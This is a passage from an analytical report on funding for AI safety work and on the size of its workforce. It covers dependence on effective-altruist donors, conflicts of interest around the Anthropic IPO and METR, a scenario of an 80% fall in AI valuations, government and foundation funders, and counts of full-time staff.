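Effective altruists may also give their money to other causes. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes animal charities preparing for donations from AI staff. Coefficient has raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expects much more funding for global health. So the IPO could make the EA community far richer without giving AI safety much more money.

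The OpenAI Foundation has weaker ties to the movement. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its AI resilience work, co-founded OpenAI. The foundation hired its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient. But it recruited Michael Belinsky from outside the EA network; he had led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences. On this evidence, the foundation is the best prospect for a large AI safety funder that doesn't depend on effective altruists for its money or its grant decisions.

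### Do they bring dependence on the companies?

That independence comes with closeness to OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs both the company and the foundation, so an organisation that wanted a grant to test OpenAI's models would be asking people with a large stake in the results. A funder can reduce this problem by letting someone else choose the projects. OpenAI gave $7.5 million of company money to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and said it would not influence which projects received it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The company can still decide whether to give again.

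Anthropic faces a similar difficulty with its staff's donations. In its safety policy, Anthropic recommends outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits likely to do such reviews. A reviewer's budget could therefore depend on Anthropic's share price even if the reviewer owned no shares.

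Donors may also avoid funding work that would hurt their employer. An EA Forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Karnofsky has argued for work that helps companies reduce risks without slowing them down, which is a reasonable strategy but also suits shareholders. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A rejection alone doesn't prove this, since a funder might think a campaign is ineffective.

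Donors who own shares in an AI company have a reason to spare the industry, but they may still support restricting it. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, yet his published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which could cost Anthropic a lot of money. However, Tallinn held his views before Anthropic existed, so a young employee whose wealth and friends all come from the company may behave differently.

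### Moskovitz's stake and the accusations about METR

Moskovitz was another early Anthropic investor. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025, according to Forbes, as summarised in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated it could be as much as 0.8% of the company. At the listing price, 0.8% would be worth about $12 billion.

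In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, accused the couple and Anthropic of a circular arrangement. His main target was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, including Anthropic's. Bass claimed that the Anthropic stake helped fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which supported METR, which in turn gave Anthropic suspiciously good safety reviews. He also said Coefficient funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he accused of promoting fear of AI to sustain the flow of money. He called for a congressional investigation, and his post drew nearly five million views. Protos reported the claims without checking them.

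Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Berger wrote that they had not gone to Coefficient. Both statements can be true, but neither identifies the nonprofit that holds the shares. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public stocks. It groups private investments under general headings and doesn't name Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell whether Good Ventures holds the shares.

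METR doesn't seem to have published a separate reply to Bass, but its existing policy answers part of the criticism. METR says it has never accepted payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It refuses money from AI companies but gets large amounts of free access to their models. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 and says donors don't control its journalism.

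Bass also makes a stronger claim, that money has bought good reviews. Supporting it would require evidence that METR went easier on Anthropic than the facts justified, and Protos reports none. METR had announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, but Protos could not say whose fortunes the money came from.

The weaker claim, that there is a conflict of interest, is more plausible. If the stake is 0.8%, a 1% rise in Anthropic's value adds about $120 million to it, more than all of METR's new commitments. Moving the shares to a nonprofit keeps that gain from making Moskovitz richer, but a network of grantmakers still has more to spend when Anthropic does well. Daniela Amodei is also married to Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, and transferring shares doesn't remove that personal connection. METR's work became more sensitive that same month, when Anthropic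 gave it eight weeks of access to employees and internal records.

Coefficient went further in October. By default, it will immediately give the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, any shares it receives for investing in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies. This is meant to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

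This is a real sacrifice, because profits from a successful safety company will buy nets instead of funding more safety research. But the policy covers only equity that Coefficient receives in future, so it doesn't affect the Anthropic stake already held by the unnamed nonprofit. Coefficient also still decides which companies to fund. The malaria charity will now own assets that could lose most of their value in an AI crash, though it has told supporters that the gift won't produce cash for some time and that it needs donations as much as ever.

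### If AI valuations fell by 80%

An 80% fall would take Anthropic from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion. Investors valued the company at $380 billion as recently as February 2026, so the fall would undo a little more than nine months of growth in its valuation. In November, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times the previous year's sales because they expected years of rapid growth. After the fall, it would be worth about eight times those sales.

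After a crash, the founders' pledge would shrink to $22 billion, still enough to pay for 12 years of AI safety funding at the planned 2026 level. The new donors could therefore remain generous if they wanted to. The more immediate danger is that many existing funders would cut their grants at the same time.

A donor's loss depends on how much of the donor's wealth is in AI companies:

percentage lost = share of wealth in AI companies × 80%

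This estimate of Moskovitz and Tuna's exposure to Anthropic is very rough. Their stake could be worth up to $12 billion. Good Ventures has $10.1 billion, and a comparison in Transformer implies that Moskovitz's personal fortune is about another $10 billion. If these sums don't overlap, up to 37% of the total is in Anthropic, and an 80% fall in the stake's value would reduce the total by up to 30%. If the stake is worth $500 million, as estimated earlier, the loss would be only about 2%.

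Nobody has published the makeup of Tallinn's wealth, so the table assumes that half is in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely in one AI company. The third column shows a case in which these three sources cut their grants in proportion to their losses and all other funders give as planned. The last column shows a harsher case, in which the crash spreads to other technology shares and frightens donors. Funders with a known stake in AI companies cut their grants by 80%, and those with unclear exposure cut theirs by 40%. Astralis, which takes no AI-company money, makes no cuts.

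| Funder | Planned for 2026, $ million | Direct losses only | Wider crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 700 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 41 | 13 |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 40 | 21 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 40 | 40 | 24 |
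| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| BlueDot, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | 33 | 33 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,852** | **1,324** | **620** |

The field would lose 29% of its planned money in the milder case and 67% in the harsher one. The $620 million left in the harsher case is still slightly more than the field received in 2025, but some organisations that had hired staff based on the 2026 plans couldn't keep them.

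Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money in Lightcone Commons would shrink together. They account for about 72% of the planned total. Longview's clients may belong in the same group, particularly if more of them come from AI companies. Macroscopic may also belong there because it makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest, including AI.

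In the harsher case, funding would be spread as widely as if it came from 5.3 equal funders, compared with 3.0 under the 2026 plans. By that measure, the field would look safer despite losing two-thirds of its money, because its largest funder would have lost the most.

The table probably exaggerates how much the OpenAI Foundation would cut its grants in a crash. Approving $1 billion a year takes only 0.6% of a $167 billion endowment, and would take only 3% if the endowment lost 80% of its value. The foundation could keep its grants steady if it had the cash, but a crash might also delay OpenAI's listing, which would leave the foundation with fewer ways to sell its shares.

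Anthropic's staff would be poorer too, just when the field needed them to replace other donors. A crash before spring would reduce the value of most of the shares they had planned to give. Kaufman argues in Transformer that charities that had already received the money could probably keep it, unlike grantees of FTX's foundation, because Anthropic's shares represent a real business. That should hold unless someone finds fraud.

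AI development might slow down as well. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at StoneX, told The Straits Times that less data-centre construction could slow Anthropic's development. That would give safety researchers more time, though a company short of cash could also be tempted to cut safety spending.

Charities can limit their exposure to a fall in AI valuations by selling donated shares quickly. Suppose an Anthropic founder gives Calder $9.6 million in shares to cover three years of funding at $3.2 million a year. If Calder sells the shares the day they arrive, it has the full three years' funding. If it keeps them in the hope of a higher price and valuations fall by 80%, it has $1.9 million, enough for about seven months.

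## Governments, universities, companies and foundations outside effective altruism

If AI shares fell sharply, most of the large donors described so far would lose money at once. Government money and fortunes made in other industries would make AI safety less exposed to such a fall. So far, governments and outside foundations mainly fund university research and governments' own testing staff, while technology companies mostly give computing time. Little of this support reaches people who work outside institutions or campaign for AI laws, and they would have the most trouble replacing EA-linked money.

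### Governments

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful AI models before release and studies how to make them safer. It had a budget of £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year. The British science department, DSIT (2025), then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, and said this would maintain current operations. That is about $80 million a year, enough to put AISI sixth in the funding table for 2026, ahead of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But AISI is mainly an employer, with over 100 technical staff, so it probably spends less than half its budget on grants.

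DSIT's plan runs for four years, longer than the three-year grants that Coefficient Giving makes to some of its largest grantees. But the plan is less binding than those grants, because DSIT calls the figures a guide and can move money away from programmes that disappoint.

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends this evenly over the three years from 2027/28, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. The same package included £295 million for defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, so more of the new money will go to protecting Britain from particular dangers than to studying AI models.

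AISI's Challenge Fund offers outsiders £50,000 to £200,000 per project. DSIT (2025) opened the fund to researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world, giving priority to work that would not happen otherwise. The Calder Institute could apply, but even the largest grant would pay for little more than one of its 20 posts.

AISI's larger grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported its launch in July 2025. By February 2026 the pool had grown to over £27 million, and AISI had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of roughly £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the pool, according to a government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

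Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support the project, as do Schmidt Sciences and the public AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia. None of the named funders belongs to the narrow group of EA-linked funders, although one of them, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has unclear ties to effective altruism. The funders don't publish a full breakdown of their contributions. Besides cash, the support on offer included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, as well as venture capital from private investors, the technology news site DIGIT reported at the launch.

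The Alignment Project's advisers are mostly academics, so it gives researchers an alternative to the usual grantmakers. But the advisers also include a Google DeepMind scientist and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest grantees. If EA-linked donors left, the project could still choose good research.

It may not have the money to do so every year. The February press release promised a second round that summer, but AISI's website for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, so for now researchers can't count on the £27 million every year. AISI does expect to run other academic grant programmes.

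Britain also funds ambitious science through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). DSIT plans to raise ARIA's budget from £220 million in 2026/27 to £400 million in 2029/30 but gives no figure for AI safety. If ARIA spent 5% of its budget on AI safety, that would be £11 million in 2026/27 and £20 million in 2029/30. Some of ARIA's AI safety money is already counted in the £27 million, because ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

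### American public money and the universities

The American counterpart to AISI is much smaller and less secure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research.

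Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will affect the center's findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring it more attention and money, and both could happen. A larger budget would help the center test more models, but the public would learn little if the center did not publish the results.

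The main new American source of AI safety funding for universities is AI Forge, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It supports research on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model), control (keeping a model's behaviour within limits) and adversarial robustness (making a model withstand deliberate attacks). All three also interest EA-linked funders, and the programme's call for responses from universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, appeared on LessWrong. But DARPA has a different purpose, which is to get reliable AI for national security.

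GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the company that runs the programme's online platform, explains the rules:

- Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and each may submit one proposal per cycle.
- The lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project.
- Awards last 12 months. In the first cycle they could not exceed $1.5 million, including overheads.
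- Proposals list computing needs separately, so these don't use up the main budget.

The limit of one proposal is severe for a university such as Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon, where several groups might qualify. A nonprofit like Calder can't lead a project, though it might join one as a subcontractor if the organisers approve. Overheads reduce what the researchers receive. If a university adds 50% to a project's direct costs, an award of $1.5 million provides $1 million for the research and $500,000 for the university.

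AI Forge's total budget is harder to establish. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects yet, and expects a new call about every six months. If each call produced ten awards of $1.5 million, the programme would distribute $30 million a year, three times what Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025. In *AI Forge*, DARPA also invites frontier AI companies to help shape how the next generation of systems is verified, so the programme may come to reflect their priorities as well as the government's.

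Universities add some job security to these grants, because they typically employ professors for longer than any one award lasts. An academic who loses an AI safety grant may keep the job but move to a different subject. Doctoral students and junior staff on short contracts have less protection, because a 12-month award doesn't cover a whole doctorate.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, and one of its senior officials expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful computing. Academics who can't afford to study large models may still do good theoretical work or experiments on small ones, but they will find it hard to test the models that leading companies are about to release.

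### Foundations

Schmidt Sciences, which supports mostly academic research, is the most established of the foundations clearly outside effective altruism. After its first 27 AI safety projects, it chose another 21, which universities began announcing in March 2026. It held three more calls for proposals that year. One, with Google DeepMind, ARIA and others, offered up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Each award could be up to $1 million over one or two years.

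By 1 November Schmidt had announced no winners from any of its three calls, although it had planned to decide on two of them by the end of the summer. Michael Belinsky, who headed its AI safety programme, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Manifund could find no named successor. The delay may have causes other than his departure. Academics who applied in May had been waiting more than five months, and Schmidt had no other AI safety call open.

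Jan Beckers' GTR AI Safety Fund is easier to apply to. He has committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. The fund supports individuals and young organisations anywhere, at any career stage. Applicants send a short proposal and a CV and should hear back within 21 days. It covers topics from loss of control and cybersecurity to international agreements, including subjects that a computer science programme would probably turn down.

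The Future of Life Institute made eight grants in 2025, the largest of which was $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. It has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reviews them and otherwise doesn't accept unsolicited requests. Its one open programme pays people to make videos and other media about AI's dangers. The institute received a large cryptocurrency gift in 2021, so it could perhaps give away more than it does, but applicants can't rely on that.

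Foundations can also drop their stated plans without much explanation. The Navigation Fund, for example, seems never to have given the $20 million a year it said it intended to give, and its website no longer mentions the plan.

Most large technology donors still give to causes other than AI safety, even when their gifts concern AI. According to Observer, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million into a fund for AI ethics and governance in 2017, mainly for work on bias and accountability. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, had donated computing worth $108.3 million by May 2026 for scientific and AI research in general. These donors already know a good deal about AI, so they probably have reasons other than a lack of information for not funding AI safety.

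### Company teams, cash and credits

The largest company contribution is probably the safety research that AI developers do themselves. They seldom publish separate budgets for it, but a team of 100 people, for example, would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 per person, five times Schmidt's AI safety grants in 2025. Company revenue and investors fund these teams, so losing every EA-linked donor would not directly affect them.

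In-house teams at AI companies can study unreleased models, which most outsiders can't. But their managers choose the questions, control what the teams publish and can reassign the staff. A government that relied on these teams would have them judge products their employers want to sell. Outside testers also depend on the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation, but the Associated Press points out that they can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

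Companies give outside researchers much more computing than cash.

| Source | Stated value | Form | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million ($267 million) | Model credits | Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab |
| NVIDIA | $250 million over five years | Computing | British researchers |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | A little over $10 million since 2023 | Cash | Safety researchers |
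| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Apparently cash | The Alignment Project |
| Mercor | $5 million | Cash and the time of its experts | American and British institutions |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 per project | Credits | Researchers studying open-weight models |
| Mace AI | One doctoral place for a year | Cash | University of Virginia |

The two largest gifts total $517 million in computing and credits. Stated cash gifts total about $22.5 million, or about 4% of the combined amount, even counting all of the Frontier Model Forum's fund as company money and all of Mercor's $5 million as cash. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts the biosecurity lab, which will work on biological threats rather than the safety of AI models, and omits Microsoft's and Amazon's contributions to the Alignment Project. Still, most of this support won't pay researchers'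 salaries.

NVIDIA will provide computing worth $50 million a year through companies that rent out its chips in Britain. Most of it is for the wider community working on the safety and security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Some will support laboratories at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, whose work also includes robotics and new AI designs. Counting the entire $250 million as AI safety funding in the sense used here would be misleading.

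Credits are useful, especially if academics can't otherwise afford to run large experiments. But their value in cash depends on what the recipient already planned to buy:

cash saved = the smaller of the credits received and the planned computing bill

Suppose Calder plans to spend $400,000 of its $4 million budget on computing, then receives $1 million in computing credits that cover all of that work. It saves $400,000, enough to fund two posts, and can run another $600,000 worth of experiments if its staff have time to design them. If Calder then loses a $3 million donor, more credits won't help it pay salaries, because the first credits already cover its whole computing bill.

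The conditions on company grants can also influence the research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models, but only for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The topics are sensible, such as whether a model's safeguards survive retraining, but researchers who want to study other kinds of systems need another funder.

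Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, will pay universities, nonprofits and small companies in the United States or Britain. Small companies are eligible only if they don't sell AI training data, which excludes Mercor's competitors. Mace AI is paying for one student to study how AI systems make decisions and may renew the place after the 2026–27 academic year (Mace AI, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's fund was the industry's main attempt at a shared grant programme. It named its latest grantees in December 2025, had announced no more by November 2026, and appears to be winding down. Its remaining money is for narrow projects on urgent problems. The fund was never large relative to the industry's wealth, and its decline suggests that AI companies will not build a lasting replacement for philanthropic grants unless required to.

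### Did AI's prominence bring new donors?

Manifund wrote in its July 2026 funder bulletin that AI's prominence had won over few new donors. The November edition omits this remark, and funders made several new commitments between the two editions.

Governments and companies responded to the year's events. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links AISI's extra funding to concern over security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* places Nvidia's gift in the same context. Neither report proves that the incidents caused the commitments, but the timing is consistent with that, and AISI's increase is large for an organisation that had expected a flat budget.

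New private donors are much harder to find. Beckers made the largest cash commitment, but his foundation dates from 2023 and had already supported groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Mercor's $5 million looks like new money from a new source, but it is less than 0.3% of the philanthropic funding planned for 2026. Mace AI is adding a doctoral place, and Thinking Machines and NVIDIA are giving credits and computing.

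The July remark has therefore held up for cash from individuals and private companies, though it would be wrong about public money or computing. There may be new donors who haven't been identified, since Astralis doesn't name everyone who gives to its pooled fund and Lightcone Commons initially listed two anonymous contributors. Four months is also a short time to test the remark. Beckers took about three years to go from starting a foundation to committing €50 million, so people persuaded by the events of summer 2026 may not make large grants until 2027 or later.

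### Which work each source will pay for

Calder could have applied for only part of this money, and some of it is available only once. The Alignment Project ($36 million), Schmidt's estimated giving for 2026 ($20 million), Beckers' fund ($10 million), the Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants ($7 million) and Mercor ($5 million) total $78 million. That is less than 8% of the roughly $1.04 billion that the narrow group of EA-linked funders is expected to provide in 2026. Adding the hypothetical $30 million from AI Forge would raise the share to about 10%. The OpenAI Foundation's AI safety grants could change this comparison considerably, but it has not published them yet.

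What the money can be used for matters more than the total. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would happen within a year if EA-linked money stopped.

| Type of work | Main sources outside EA | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | Alignment Project, AI Forge, Schmidt Sciences, company credits | Yes, though smaller |
| Evaluations | AISI, its American counterpart, AI companies | Partly |
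| Speculative theory | Some Alignment Project and DARPA grants | Only for academics with suitable topics |
| Policy advocacy | Future of Life Institute and, for some subjects, Beckers' fund | Hardly any |
| Grants to individuals | Beckers' fund and a few fellowships | Very little |

Academic research has the best prospects. A professor who works on interpretability could approach AISI, AI Forge or Mercor for funding, and later perhaps Schmidt, without convincing anyone from the EA network. The experiments could be much the same for each funder, but the professor might have to describe them differently, since DARPA cares about reliable weapons and intelligence systems while Mercor lists sandbox escape, in which a model breaks out of the isolated environment where researchers test it.

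Evaluations would continue in Britain because AISI employs its own testers. American evaluators are in a weaker position. METR's $71 million in new commitments is seven times the yearly budget of the American government's testing center, so the center could not replace METR. AI companies could easily afford to fund METR, but it refuses their money. Public contracts would be the best alternative, provided the government let evaluators publish unwelcome results.

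Theory is harder to classify because only some of it suits academic funders. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes a programme that combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can check a system's conclusions by proof. More speculative questions, such as how to make a highly capable AI accept correction even when this conflicts with its goals, have fewer supporters. A small fund for that problem at Lightcone Infrastructure received more than 100 applications in its first round and gave eight of them a total of $132,000. A theorist without a university post would struggle to replace even grants of that size.

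Almost no other funder could replace EA-linked donors in supporting policy advocacy. Governments are unlikely to pay groups to lobby them, and an AI company that funded a campaign for stricter laws would be suspected of promoting the laws it preferred. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, but its $7 million of grants in 2025 also covered research, conferences and media. If EA-linked donors left, advocacy groups would depend heavily on the institute and on public donations.

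Individuals who need grants would also be badly affected. Manifund's sister project grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in 2026 and could fund only 33 of the 581 applications it received. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient supports, had made 1,181 quick grants averaging about $3,000 and 95 career grants averaging about $59,000 by 1 November. Beckers' fund could match BlueDot's yearly total if it gave everything to individuals, but it also supports organisations and has a staff of four. Thinking Machines' credits might help someone run an experiment over a few months, but they wouldn't cover living expenses.

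Calder would be better placed than these individuals because it can take government contracts and apply to AISI's Challenge Fund. If its EA-linked donors left, it could probably continue some of its testing and shift toward work on cybersecurity or biological threats, for which public money is growing fastest. A Calder researcher who wanted to leave to spend a year on an unpopular theory of AI control would have far fewer funders to apply to.

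## How many people work on AI safety and how they got there

AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count part-time staff as fractions of a full-time post) in 2025, according to the best count. Nobody knows what share of them came through effective altruism, and the relevant surveys mostly describe people who joined before 2023. This makes it hard to judge how much the field would suffer if effective altruism stopped supplying recruits.

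### From 400 to 1,100

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. Where only part of a non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, he guessed how large that part was.

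He plotted the number of organisations and FTEs for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted curves to them. On those curves, technical organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%, while non-technical organisations and staff each grew by about 30%. His totals for 2022 and 2025 imply faster growth, at 26% a year for technical staff, 71% for non-technical staff and 40% for the whole field.

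The 71% is probably too high, because the 2022 estimate seems to have missed people. Organisations founded before 2022 account for 253 of the 489 non-technical FTEs McAleese lists for 2025. For his 2022 figure of 100 to be right, those organisations would have had to grow to two and a half times their size in three years. Some of the growth is certainly real. He found 45 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, though researchers can add the tag without changing jobs.

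There seems to be no 2026 update. Another year of growth at the fitted rates would bring the total to about 1,400 in September 2026, but that may be too low. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he counted 604. Philanthropic funding is also expected to more than triple between 2025 and 2026, although organisations need time to turn grants into filled jobs.

### Who employs them

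The table groups the active organisations on McAleese's lists by type of employer. His itemised figures add up to slightly less than his rounded total. Some of the grouping is debatable. For example, two Chinese institutes with 15 FTEs between them are classed here as nonprofits but could be classed as government.

| Employer | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
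| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 254 | 331 | 585 | 54% |
| Universities | 136 | 53 | 189 | 17% |
| Governments | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
| Leading AI developers | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| Other companies | 73 | 0 | 73 | 7% |
| **Total** | **604** | **489** | **1,093** | **100%** |

Governments and companies employ 29% of the staff and could keep paying them without philanthropic funding. Nonprofits employ more than half of the staff and would be most at risk if that funding ended. University groups fall in between, because professors' jobs are safer than those of their students and junior researchers.

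Jobs are much less concentrated than funding. The largest employer on the lists, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 75 FTEs, or 7% of the total, while Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of traced philanthropic money in the same year. A researcher who falls out with one employer therefore has many others to try, but many of these share a main funder.

### Where the field ends

A commenter from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. McAleese agreed that he was using the first number as a proxy for the second.

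The commenter also thought the center had about 18 technical FTEs, rather than the 10 McAleese had listed. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought its listed figure of 25 FTEs was too high, guessing that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The two corrections together lower the total by only about 11, but they suggest that the figures for single organisations can be badly wrong even if the errors partly cancel out.

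Missing organisations are a bigger problem. Neither list includes BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours or RAND, a large American policy research organisation. Anthropic appears only on the technical list. McAleese gives AISI 50 technical FTEs, although it has over 100 technical staff. Commenters also said the lists were missing Chinese research groups and American university programmes that call their subject "responsible AI".

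A count of researchers should also exclude the 48 FTEs in the technical total who work at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work.

80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now have full-time AI safety roles. If McAleese's count included all of them, about nine in ten of the people he counted would have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. Many of those roles must be at organisations he left out or have begun after he finished counting.

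The total also depends on whether training for AI safety work counts as doing it. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support new entrants, expect about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows to train in 2026. If each trained full time for three months, they would add 575 FTEs over the year, more than McAleese's total for the whole non-technical field.

The boundary matters most in academia. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 review of mostly peer-reviewed research, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found much practical work on the safety of existing AI systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability. They argue that presenting AI safety as mainly about existential risk can exclude researchers who come to it from other directions. A list of AI safety organisations would leave out many of these researchers. McAleese gives the example of a language model researcher who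 divides their time between safety and ordinary performance tests.

We can't work out the number of jobs from a review of papers, because a paper with five authors could represent five years of full-time work, or only five months if each author spent a month on it. But counting academics who work on safety could make the field look much less dependent on EA. Suppose that 60% of McAleese's 1,100 FTEs came through EA, and that another 1,000 academics came through their departments. Including those academics would lower EA's share of the field from 60% to 31%.

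The narrower count is more useful for the removal test because it covers most of the organisations that EA-linked donors fund. The wider count is better for judging how much safety research would continue in some form.

### Three careers

Calling yourself an effective altruist, first hearing about AI safety through EA, and getting help from an EA organisation are different things, though people often treat them as the same. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal collects accounts of people who entered the field with different combinations of the three. Bergal recruits people to the field for Coefficient Giving and chose the examples herself, so they show some of the routes in but not how common each one is.

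Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, came across LessWrong and EA at 14 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. At Cambridge he made friends through the EA group but still expected to go into finance. On a call, an 80,000 Hours adviser persuaded him that he could try AI safety without being sure he wanted to do it for life, and introduced him to people already doing the work.

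Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, got a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, began research in the field in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and took part in MATS the next year. He says the grant ended his worries about whether the work was financially responsible, and that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

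Adam Kaufman had worried about superintelligence from an early age but assumed it wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety student team, met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood, and then went to work there.

Nanda is EA-linked in the narrow sense, because an EA group and an EA adviser helped bring him into AI safety. For Hobbhahn and Kaufman, only the broad definition clearly applies, because EA-linked money paid for steps they took. It is unclear from the three accounts whether any of them calls himself an effective altruist today.

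Kaufman's route also shows why doing without EA's recruiters is a separate problem from doing without its money. A student AI safety group can recruit people who have no interest in EA, but it may still close if Coefficient stops supporting such groups.

### What the surveys asked

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, ran two surveys to find out which of its grants had influenced people's careers. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first, for which staff and their advisers invited people they thought likely to do a lot of good. Bergal reports on the second, which her team ran in 2023. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* covered the whole EA community.

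AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 125 researchers who work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), according to *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). The company also surveyed effective altruists, and its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 375 participants across both groups.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What it asked | Main result |
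|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (Rose) | September–November 2020 | Up to 217 people, mostly involved or interested in work on the long-term future | What had most increased the good they expected to do | 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer came out highest |
| EA Survey (Rethink Priorities) | 2020 | Roughly 2,000 people in the EA community | How they first heard of EA, and what helped them get involved | 16.3% first heard from a personal contact and 12.8% from 80,000 Hours; 50.7% called 80,000 Hours important |
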